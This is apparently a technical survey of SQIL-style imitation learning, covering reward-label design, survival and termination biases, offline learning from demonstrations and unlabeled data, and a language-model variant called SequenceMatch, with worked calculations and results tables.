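DSQIL beats SQIL in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and number of demonstrations. Its largest gains are on HalfCheetah with 4 or 8 demonstrations and on Walker2D with 2. With 16 or more, the two methods' scores are within 4 percent of each other on every task. The paper says DSQIL does better on HalfCheetah regardless of the amount of expert data, but with two demonstrations DSQIL scored slightly below SQIL, and BC beat both.

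This pattern fits better with DSQIL improving how SQIL learns from scarce data than with DSQIL correcting where SQIL ends up. If the decaying reward were the main problem and DSQIL had fixed it, the advantage should persist when demonstrations are plentiful. SQIL's score on HalfCheetah with 8 demonstrations also has an uncertainty of ±2,151, larger than the score itself, so that comparison is better evidence about SQIL's reliability than about its typical performance. DSQIL reintroduces the second network that SQIL was designed to avoid.

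### RIZE: labels that follow the rewards

*RIZE* criticizes fixed labels for treating all tasks and all state-action pairs alike. Its method replaces them with two adjustable targets, λ_E for the expert's data and λ_A for the agent's, which start at 10 and 5. The learner maximizes

E_expert[r_Q] − E_agent[r_Q] − H(π) − c (E_expert[(r_Q − λ_E)²] + E_agent[(r_Q − λ_A)²]).

After each update to Q, each target moves a small step towards the average implied reward on its own data. The targets vary between tasks and over time, but all transitions from the same source share one target.

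Completing the square shows that Q actually fits the labels λ_E + 1/(2c) for the expert and λ_A − 1/(2c) for the agent. *RIZE* used c = 0.1 on three of its four tasks, which makes the initial labels 15 and 0, and c = 0.5 on Humanoid, which makes them 11 and 4. The temperature (the entropy weight) is 0.05 in the tests with three demonstrations, so the gap between the labels is 140 to 300 times the temperature. In SQIL as published, this ratio is 1. Much of the difference between the two methods could therefore come from *RIZE*'s less random policy, whether or not the targets move.

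The paper includes a lemma that the implied reward always converges to a value between the two targets. Its proof minimizes only the squared penalty and leaves out E_expert[r_Q] − E_agent[r_Q]. With those terms included, the reward can lie up to 1/(2c) outside the targets, and the targets then follow it. If the expert's and agent's data do not overlap and c = 0.1, the fitted reward on the expert's data is always 5 above λ_E, so λ_E keeps rising. λ_A keeps falling for the same reason.

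As the agent approaches the expert, the implied rewards on the two data sets become similar and the targets converge. If the targets started at 10 and 5 and adjusted at the same rate, they would meet at 7.5. The labels would still be 12.5 and 2.5, because the 1/(2c) terms remain. The adjustable targets strengthen the incentive to imitate when the agent is far from the expert and weaken it as the agent gets closer, without removing it.

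*RIZE* reports that a high learning rate for the target λ_A destabilizes training and that a poor starting value can also hurt. Training tolerates changes to λ_E much better. The paper does not explain the sensitivity to λ_A, but one would expect it when a target follows the reward it is supposed to limit.

The evidence that moving the targets helps is weak. On Ant with three demonstrations, *RIZE* tried setting one target or both to 0. Versions with only one nonzero target did not reach expert level consistently, and they got worse over time. But the ablation did not include constant targets of 10 and 5, and on three of the four tasks λ_A hardly changed during training. *RIZE* also replaces the ordinary Q-network with one that estimates the whole distribution of returns, and no ablation removes that change. Its results could come from moving the targets, from better constants, or from the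 new network.

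## What goes wrong when episodes can end?

In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to both of SQIL's reward labels leaves the policy unchanged. But many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails. SQIL gives the state after the end a value of zero, while every step before it has an effective reward between 0 and 1. Continuing is therefore never worth less than having stopped, even if the expert was trying to finish quickly.

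### When circling pays more than finishing

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the expert finishes a task in 10 steps. If the agent matches the expert and λ is 1, each step has an effective reward of 0.5, so finishing is worth

0.5 × (1 − 0.99^10) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 4.8.

Suppose the agent can circle forever through demonstrated steps, taking them nine times as often as the expert does. Each of these steps then has an effective reward of 0.1, so circling is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The agent earns a fifth as much per step but more than twice as much in total.

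Subtracting 0.5 from every reward reverses the order. Finishing is now worth 0 and circling −40, because the deduction applies 10 times if the agent finishes and forever if it circles. If the deduction also continued after the end, as it would in a never-ending task, finishing would be worth −45.2 and circling −40, so circling would still be better.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this survival bias in GAIL when its reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. In their example, the expert goes from state s1 to s2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent can also go back from s2 to s1 and repeat the first step. At γ = 0.99, one detour increases the agent's discounted return unless the reward for the first step is below about 2 percent of the reward for the last. For an agent that makes one detour, an ideal discriminator gives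 a ratio of 63 percent between these rewards. SQIL's effective rewards for the same agent are 0.5 for the first step and 0.67 for the last, a ratio of 75 percent.

SQIL's effective reward for a step falls when the agent overuses it, but not by enough to stop the circling in this example, according to a calculation that is not in the papers. If the agent circles forever, half of its transitions repeat the expert's first step. That step also makes up half of the demonstrations, so its effective reward stays at 0.5. The last step, which the agent never takes, has a reward of 1. With a hard maximum, going round again from s2 is worth 0.99 × 0.5/(1 − 0.99²), or about 24.9, while finishing is worth 1.

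Matching the expert, by contrast, is unstable here. It would give both demonstrated steps a reward of 0.5, so finishing from s2 would be worth 0.5, while making one detour first would be worth 0.985.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) analyzes a fixed positive reward for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action. Under this reward, an agent can follow the expert until the last step, then alternate forever between a wrong action and a rewarded one. This earns more than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618, however long the task is. Ciosek's reward is of this kind, but its guarantee covers only tasks that never end. In the three-state example, SQIL's falling reward raises the threshold for endless circling to about 0.78, still far below the usual values of γ.

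The entropy bonus makes the bias worse. With two actions at every step, wandering at random forever with no reward has a soft value of 69 at temperature 1 and 6.9 at temperature 0.1. Both values exceed the 4.8 for finishing the 10-step task. At temperature 1, subtracting 0.5 from the rewards would not discourage wandering, because each step would still earn 0.19 once the entropy bonus is included.

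### The danger of negative rewards

Negative rewards cause the opposite problem in tasks where the aim is to survive. Suppose a walking robot has stumbled and can either take 10 unfamiliar steps to regain the expert's gait or fall at once, which ends the episode. With SQIL's labels, the recovery steps earn nothing, but every later step earns 0.5, so recovering is worth 0.99^10 × 50 ≈ 45.2 and falling is worth 0. After subtracting 0.5 from every reward, recovering is worth −4.8 and falling is worth −0.5, so the robot does better by falling.

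Kostrikov and colleagues describe this termination bias in GAIL with the reward log D, which is never positive. Another common reward, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign, but they note that it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert. An untrained agent may then learn to end episodes instead of imitating the expert.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tests for these biases. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step has a true reward of +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation succeeded in the second and failed in the first. Freire and colleagues did not test SQIL, but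 the calculation above suggests that it would tend to prolong episodes.

Either bias can look like successful imitation if it suits the task. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced GAIL's discriminator with one that always output 0.5, which gave the agent the same positive reward at every step. The agent reached about 1,000 points on Hopper without any demonstrations, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed BC. SQIL's labels also favor staying upright, so a good score on Hopper is not purely evidence of imitation.

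Kostrikov and colleagues tested GAIL with the same positive reward on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push it next to another as quickly as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, GAIL failed completely until they changed how it handled the end of an episode.

Jena and colleagues found similar failures on five grid-world tasks, with three random seeds each. GAIL with the positive reward succeeded in 3 percent of test episodes on the easiest task and in none on the others, with episodes running until the time limit. With the negative reward, it succeeded in 83 to 100 percent of episodes. An agent trained with a constant negative reward, without learning from demonstrations, solved the easiest task every time. On a task where the agent had to open the red door out of four, and opening any door ended the episode, the agent trained with the constant reward opened the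 red door only 38 percent of the time.

### How did SQIL do on tasks of both kinds?

Reddy and colleagues argue that a final reward of zero neither helped nor harmed SQIL much. Their experiments included tasks where ending an episode is always bad, such as walking without falling, and tasks where success requires ending it, such as landing. But they did not run SQIL with any other final reward, so they inferred this from its overall success.

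They ran both the original GAIL and a corrected version. The original implicitly gives the end of an episode zero reward. The corrected version uses a remedy from Kostrikov and colleagues, which adds an artificial final state that leads only to itself. An extra input marks that state, so the discriminator can learn a reward for it.

| Task | What usually ends an episode | Sign of original GAIL's reward | Original GAIL compared with SQIL | Corrected GAIL compared with SQIL |
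|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Losing one of five lives | Positive | Better | Worse |
| Space Invaders | Losing one of three lives | Positive | About equal | Worse |
| Pong | The end of the game | Positive | Worse | Worse |
| Lunar Lander, shifted start | Landing | Negative | Better (0.98 against 0.89) | Worse (0.67 against 0.89) |

In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent received an end-of-episode signal after every lost life, so a reward that favored survival suited the goal. In Lunar Lander, a negative reward favored landing quickly. Reddy and colleagues say that the original GAIL was "accidentally biased in the right way" and treat the corrected version as the fairer baseline. The correction made no useful difference on Car Racing, where both versions scored close to random play.

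That choice of baseline favors SQIL on the two Atari games. Like the original GAIL, SQIL combines non-negative rewards with a value of zero at the end of an episode, which gives it a helpful bias that the corrected GAIL lacks. SQIL's lead over the corrected version may come partly from this bias, so the original version is the closer comparison.

Lunar Lander is better evidence for Reddy and colleagues' claim, because SQIL's bias there works against the goal, yet SQIL still landed 89 percent of the time from the shifted start. A lander may have no easy way to circle, since it would have to climb again to repeat its descent. The tiny λ may also have helped. It gave the agent's own transitions only a millionth of their usual weight, and the value of endless hovering builds up through those transitions. Neither explanation has direct experimental support. The score also comes from the best 100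 consecutive episodes, so it would not show whether an agent that had learned to land later learned to hover.

### LS-IQ's value for the final state

The remedy of Kostrikov and colleagues requires a learned reward, so SQIL can't use it unchanged. Al-Hafez and colleagues use the fixed labels instead. In LS-IQ, the final state has the value it would have if the last label continued forever:

V(final) = r_max/(1 − γ) after an expert transition, and r_min/(1 − γ) after an agent transition.

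With labels of 2 and −2 and γ = 0.99, these values are 200 and −200. IQ-Learn instead sets the final value to zero, so the step that ends an episode has a target of only 2 or −2.

Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a similar formula with GAIL's learned reward and found it much less stable than learning the final state's value through ordinary updates. This is likely because the formula multiplies the final reward by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so even a small change in the discriminator's output would produce a large change in the target. LS-IQ avoids this problem because its labels are constant.

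The same formula would work with SQIL's labels, although neither Reddy and colleagues nor Al-Hafez and colleagues report trying it. The target for a final step would be 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in the demonstrations and 0 for the same step in the agent's data. If the agent matches the expert, the two targets average 50. The table applies the formula to the two earlier examples, ignoring entropy.

| Labels | Value after the end | Finish the task | Circle forever | Recover from a stumble | Fall at once |
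|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Zero | 4.8 | 10 | 45.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | Zero | 0 | −40 | −4.8 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | LS-IQ's formula | 50 | 10 | 45.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | LS-IQ's formula | 0 | −40 | −4.8 | −50 |

With a final value of zero, each pair of labels produces the right preference in one task and the wrong one in the other. With LS-IQ's formula, both pairs favor finishing by 40 and recovering by 45.2. The formula values the end of an episode as if the task continued forever, so adding a constant to the labels doesn't change these margins.

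The formula leaves out entropy, which is one reason LS-IQ keeps the entropy bonus out of its Q-function. A soft Q-function would need to include the entropy of staying in the final state forever, or it would again assign a higher value to wandering than to finishing.

Al-Hafez and colleagues tested their formula on a point mass that starts in one of four squares and has to reach a green area in the middle. Entering a red area ends the episode. The expert takes the shortest path and never enters the red area. The agent reached the goal consistently with LS-IQ's treatment of final states, but not with IQ-Learn's.

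This test compares LS-IQ with IQ-Learn, not SQIL, and it examines termination bias, which comes from giving the agent's transitions a negative label. SQIL labels them 0, so its agent has no penalties to avoid by entering the red area. The result supports using the new final value in methods with negative labels, but it doesn't show whether that value would stop a SQIL agent from circling.

Their Humanoid experiment has the same limitation. Using labels of 2 and −2 and clipped targets, the version with the new final value learned the task, and its Q-values for steps that ended an episode fell to −200. Without the new final value, those Q-values averaged between −2 and −6, and some seeds failed. In the failed seeds, the average value of continuing was close to or below that of ending the episode, as termination bias would predict. The version that Al-Hafez and colleagues call equivalent to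 SQIL also had symmetric labels, so its failures cannot be attributed to SQIL's original labels.

An imitation method also needs to distinguish good endings from bad ones. Jena and colleagues criticize the single artificial final state that Kostrikov and colleagues use, because a large reward there can make a wrong ending attractive to the agent. In their own version of that method, the agent opened the correct door only 26 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for GAIL with the reward log D − log(1 − D). LS-IQ should handle this better because it assigns a low value to endings that only the agent reaches and a higher value to those the expert reaches. But it treats every ending in the demonstrations as desirable. If an expert loses its last life in a game, LS-IQ assigns that loss the same target as an endless run of expert behavior.

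### Time limits are not real endings

Many episodes stop only because the experimenter has set a time limit. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes this truncation from termination, in which the task itself ends. Older versions of Gym used the same signal for both. A time limit that is part of the task counts as termination, but the agent then needs to observe how much time remains.

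Treating a time limit as a real ending would distort SQIL's values. If an expert walks steadily until the time limit and the agent matches it, then with an effective reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last step should be worth about 50. A learner that makes this mistake values that step at 0.5, which also lowers the values of similar states earlier in the walk.

The developers of imitation, a library that includes a DQN version of SQIL, warn against environments where episode length varies. Episodes in these environments typically end on success, as in MountainCar, or on failure, as in CartPole. One way to avoid the problem is to make every episode the same length and keep recording after the task is done. The demonstrations then include steps at the goal, each with a reward of 1, so SQIL can learn that staying there is valuable without a special formula for the end of an episode.

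## Can the idea work from recorded data alone?

All the versions of SQIL discussed so far let the agent practice. For a real robot, practice may be too slow, expensive or dangerous, which leaves the learner with only recordings. Without new transitions to label with a reward of 0, SQIL loses half of each training batch.

Nothing then lowers the value of actions the expert never took, as in the one-step problem. The same is true of the cart, even though its expert keeps returning to the same state. SQIL's loss is

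(Q(lane, left) − 1 − 0.9 V(lane))².

If the cart steers left with probability p, then Q(lane, left) equals V(lane) + log p. For any p above 0, the loss is zero when V(lane) = 10(1 − log p). A cart that steers right 99 percent of the time, with a V(lane) of about 56, therefore has zero loss, as the expert does.

A neural network may still generalize well enough to prefer the expert's actions, as it did from the normal start in the Lunar Lander ablation. But Garg and colleagues tried SQIL on recorded demonstrations alone and found it was not competitive, though they give no scores.

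### IQ-Learn without practice

IQ-Learn has a version for this setting. It estimates the initial-value term from the expert's own transitions, which again turns the unpenalized part of the objective into the BC loss. With the squared penalty, the learner minimizes

−E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + c E_expert[r_Q(s,a)²].

This is RBC without agent samples. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) likewise notes that imitation methods of this kind become a form of regularized cloning when they train only on demonstrations.

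The BC term lowers the Q-values of actions the expert never took, which SQIL does using the agent's transitions. Garg and colleagues point out that the objective is the same as that of conservative Q-learning (CQL) with all rewards set to 0. CQL is a reinforcement learning method for recorded data that keeps the values of actions missing from the data low.

With a table of Q-values and a deterministic expert, the penalty does not change the best policy. The cart's implied reward in the lane is log p + 0.1 V(lane), and the learner can shift V(lane) freely without changing p, so it can bring the penalty to zero for any policy. The BC term alone then determines how the cart steers. On the verge, the Q-values remain arbitrary because the penalty covers only transitions the expert made. Any advantage over BC has to come from how a neural network generalizes.

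Garg and colleagues did find an advantage for IQ-Learn. They tested it on CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and Lunar Lander with 1 to 15 demonstrations. To make the tasks harder, they kept only every 20th step of each demonstration in the first two and every 5th step in Lunar Lander. Over ten random seeds, IQ-Learn outperformed BC, ValueDICE and two other methods that learn from recorded data on all three tasks. With one demonstration, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole.

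On Lunar Lander with a single demonstration, two other penalties worked about as well as the squared penalty, and a third, which corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, did worse. The squared form matters for deriving a constant label, but good performance doesn't seem to depend on it.

Garg and colleagues also trained on one CartPole demonstration with γ set to 0. Training became unstable and the agent's score fell sharply over time, whereas training with γ = 0.99 stayed stable. They attribute the difference to information about the dynamics. However, setting γ to 0 turns the penalty into one on the Q-values themselves, so the test compares two kinds of regularization.

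A simulated reaching task gives a better idea of how much practice helps. The target moves to a random position in each episode, and the expert scores about 990.

| Demonstrations | IQ-Learn, recordings only | IQ-Learn with practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |

BC scored 325 with 50 demonstrations. Without practice, IQ-Learn matched that score with fewer than half as many. But IQ-Learn scored higher when it had five demonstrations and could practice than when it had only 20 demonstrations. These results come from one task and were reported without error bars.

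### Labeling other recordings 0

A laboratory often has recordings other than demonstrations, such as failed attempts, runs of early controllers or data from other tasks. These recordings can replace the transitions that SQIL collects from the agent. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) tested this scheme in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. They call it flat rewards and compare it to SQIL. Every step of a demonstration gets a reward of 1, and every step of an unlabeled recording gets 0.

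Some unlabeled recordings may show the task done well, but the scheme marks them as worthless, making them false negatives. SQIL has the same problem once its agent improves, but here it exists from the start.

In the tabular case, giving successful unlabeled steps a reward of 0 does limited damage. Suppose a quarter of the unlabeled episodes succeed in the same way as the demonstrations, and each batch contains equal numbers of transitions from the two sets. A step typical of success is then a quarter as frequent in the unlabeled data as in the demonstrations, so its effective reward is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, still above the 0 for a step that occurs only in failures. A recorded recovery is also useful if it leads to a demonstrated state. However, a successful technique that appears in no demonstration gets no reward.

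Neural networks can do much worse than this. Żołna and colleagues used camera images from a simulated robot arm on four block-handling tasks, with 8,000 recorded episodes per task. About a quarter of the episodes were successful, and each successful one had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration, so about 15 successful episodes were labeled 0 for every demonstration.

To learn from recordings, they used critic-regularized regression (CRR), which clones a recorded action only if that action has a higher Q-value than the policy's own choice. This keeps the policy close to actions that appear in the data. The table shows scores averaged over three seeds on two of the tasks. An episode lasts 400 steps, and each step with the task solved earns 1.

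| Method | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|
| BC on demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| BC on all recordings | 103 | 210 |
| Flat rewards of 1 and 0 | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward, corrected for false negatives | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The learned reward comes from a classifier that separates demonstrations from unlabeled recordings. As with DSQIL, an ideal classifier would reproduce the effective reward of the flat labels, so the learned reward probably does better on Slide because it generalizes better. To prevent memorization, Żołna and colleagues randomly altered the training images and trained the classifier on only half of the unlabeled data. They describe flat rewards as equivalent to a completely overfitted classifier. This fairly directly supports the suspicion that a network can memorize SQIL's labels instead of averaging them.

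The correction for false negatives is called positive-unlabeled learning. If a share η of the unlabeled data shows success, the average loss on that data is η times the loss on successes plus 1 − η times the loss on failures. The demonstrations supply an estimate of the loss on successes, and subtracting it leaves the loss on failures, without anyone having to identify them. The classifier R minimizes

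η E_demo[−log R] + E_unlabeled[−log(1 − R)] − η E_demo[−log(1 − R)].

The correction assumes that unlabeled successes resemble the demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues also set η to 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the arm's episodes succeeded, so the correction was rough. It still raised the score on both tasks in the table.

The choice of reinforcement learning method mattered too. A version of GAIL that trained an ordinary actor and critic on these recordings scored close to zero.

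### When are the zeros good enough?

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports better results with rewards of zero. Its method, unlabeled data sharing (UDS), keeps the true rewards on a small labeled set and assigns 0, the lowest possible reward, to all other data. It therefore tests only the zero reward, one of the two that SQIL uses.

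They prove a bound on the learned policy's performance in which two sources of error compete. The first is the bias from wrong rewards:

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ (d_data − d_π) (1 − f) r

Here r is the true reward of a state-action pair, d_data and d_π are the pair's frequencies in the combined data and under the learned policy, and f is the share of its transitions that are labeled. The average label is f times r, which is SQIL's effective reward when r is 1. The second source is sampling error, which shrinks as the data for each state grow. The bias grows linearly with the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), but sampling error grows with the square of the horizon, so a lot of wrongly labeled data can still help in long tasks.

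If the labeled and unlabeled data come from the same policy, f is the same everywhere. The zeros then scale every reward by the same constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. Yu and colleagues tested this and other combinations on Hopper, with 10,000 labeled transitions and about a million unlabeled ones. The scores are averages over ten seeds.

| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zeros on the rest | True rewards on the rest |
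|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium quality | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium quality | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

In the first row, 99 percent of the expert's transitions carry a reward of 0, yet adding them brings the agent's score close to the one it gets with true rewards. In the third row, the extra data hurt performance, but true rewards give no better result, so the labels are not the cause. The fourth row is the only one where the zero rewards make useful data harmful.

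A filter fixed both bad cases by admitting an unlabeled transition only if its estimated value was high compared with the values in the labeled set. The scores rose to 78.1 and 33.2, slightly above those for labeled data alone.

Yu and colleagues also found that zero rewards often work better than a learned reward. In a medium-sized maze with 10,000 labeled expert transitions, UDS scored 82.7, a learned reward scored 0 and labeled data alone scored 17.2. Their explanation is that a zero reward can only be too low, while a learned reward can also be too high, which steers the policy toward states where the reward is overestimated.

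This seems to contradict Żołna and colleagues, whose learned reward beat flat labels. Images alone do not explain the difference, since UDS raised the average success rate from 60.8 to 67.3 percent on ten image-based tasks. A more likely cause is which frames are labeled 1. Flat rewards assign a 1 to every frame of a demonstration, including the opening frames, which look the same in failed episodes. A network can fit these contradictory labels only by memorizing them. In the image-based tasks of Yu and colleagues, only success received a 1. No experiment has isolated this difference, and the indirect evidence is mixed. When Żołna and colleagues discouraged their classifier from telling the first ten frames apart, the score rose from 173 to 224 on Slide but fell from 232 to 178 on Stack Banana.

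Zero rewards also help only if the recorded data contain a route from the unlabeled states to the demonstrated ones. Watson and colleagues combined demonstrations of simulated walking and running with the stored experience of separate learning agents. No method they tested solved the tasks with few demonstrations. They attribute this to the lack of overlap between the two data sets, which left the learner with almost no reward signal. With more demonstrations, their own method did reasonably well. It first clones the expert and then uses the clone's log-probabilities as a reward, so part of its success came from starting with a good clone.

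### Language models

Fine-tuning a language model on example texts is behavioral cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the usual loss is −log π. The model's raw scores for the tokens serve as Q-values. Choosing a token appends it to the text, so the next state is known in advance and the learner can compute Q(s,a) − γV(s′) from the text alone. The extra penalty on variable outcomes also disappears because the transitions are not random.

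The method in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this to minimize the RBC loss on demonstrations alone. Its temporal-difference penalty compares values at successive steps. If the learner has a separate Q-value for every token after every partial text, the penalty has little effect on long texts. Suppose the demonstrations answer a prompt with text A 80 percent of the time and text B 20 percent of the time, and the answers differ from the first token. With a penalty weight of 0.5 and γ = 1, the best policy chooses A 68 percent of the time if each answer is a single token, and 79.8 percent of the time if each answer has 100 tokens. The effect is smaller for longer answers because the learner can spread the same total reward over more steps, which makes the sum of squares smaller. This calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that any substantial gain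 over plain fine-tuning has to come from generalization, as with IQ-Learn on CartPole.

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) has the language model generate its own text during training. This requires no outside environment, because the model's actions only change its own text. The aim is to reduce the compounding errors of cloning. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being an error, 63 percent of 100-token texts contain at least one.

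Cundy and Ermon's method, SequenceMatch, adapts IQ-Learn and penalizes the implied reward on both the training texts and the model's own. By the same argument as for LS-IQ, this amounts, apart from an entropy term, to fitting that reward to a positive label on the training texts and a negative one on the model's. SequenceMatch is therefore closer to SQIL than the demonstration-only loss is. As the weight on entropy goes to zero, its loss becomes the ordinary fine-tuning loss with less weight on later tokens. To handle endings, Cundy and Ermon treat a finished text as a state that leads only to itself and include its endless future in the loss.

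The model also has a backspace action that deletes the last token, since a bad token may have no sensible continuation. Human texts contain no examples of backspacing, so the training texts have occasional random tokens added, each followed by a backspace.

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,000 questions about addition and subtraction in different number bases. The model answered more of the 200 test questions correctly when trained with SequenceMatch than with ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement was small when the training data had no inserted errors, and therefore no examples of backspacing. Given four partial answers that began with wrong digits, the SequenceMatch model deleted them each time, though it did not always finish with the right answer. The accuracy results come from only two training runs per setting.

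For general web text, they measured MAUVE, which scores how closely generated text resembles human text, and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

| Training method | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 6.99 ± 0.02 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 7.02 ± 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 7.10 ± 0.02 |
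| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 7.13 ± 0.03 |

Adding backspace alone did not help, so the new loss seems to matter. But the comparison did not include SequenceMatch without backspace, and the simpler penalty on repetition scored within the margin of error of SequenceMatch. The gain in MAUVE came with a 2 percent increase in perplexity, which is unsurprising because ordinary fine-tuning directly minimizes the logarithm of perplexity. SequenceMatch also has to generate text during training, which is slow. Cundy and Ermon save time by reusing generated texts from a replay buffer.
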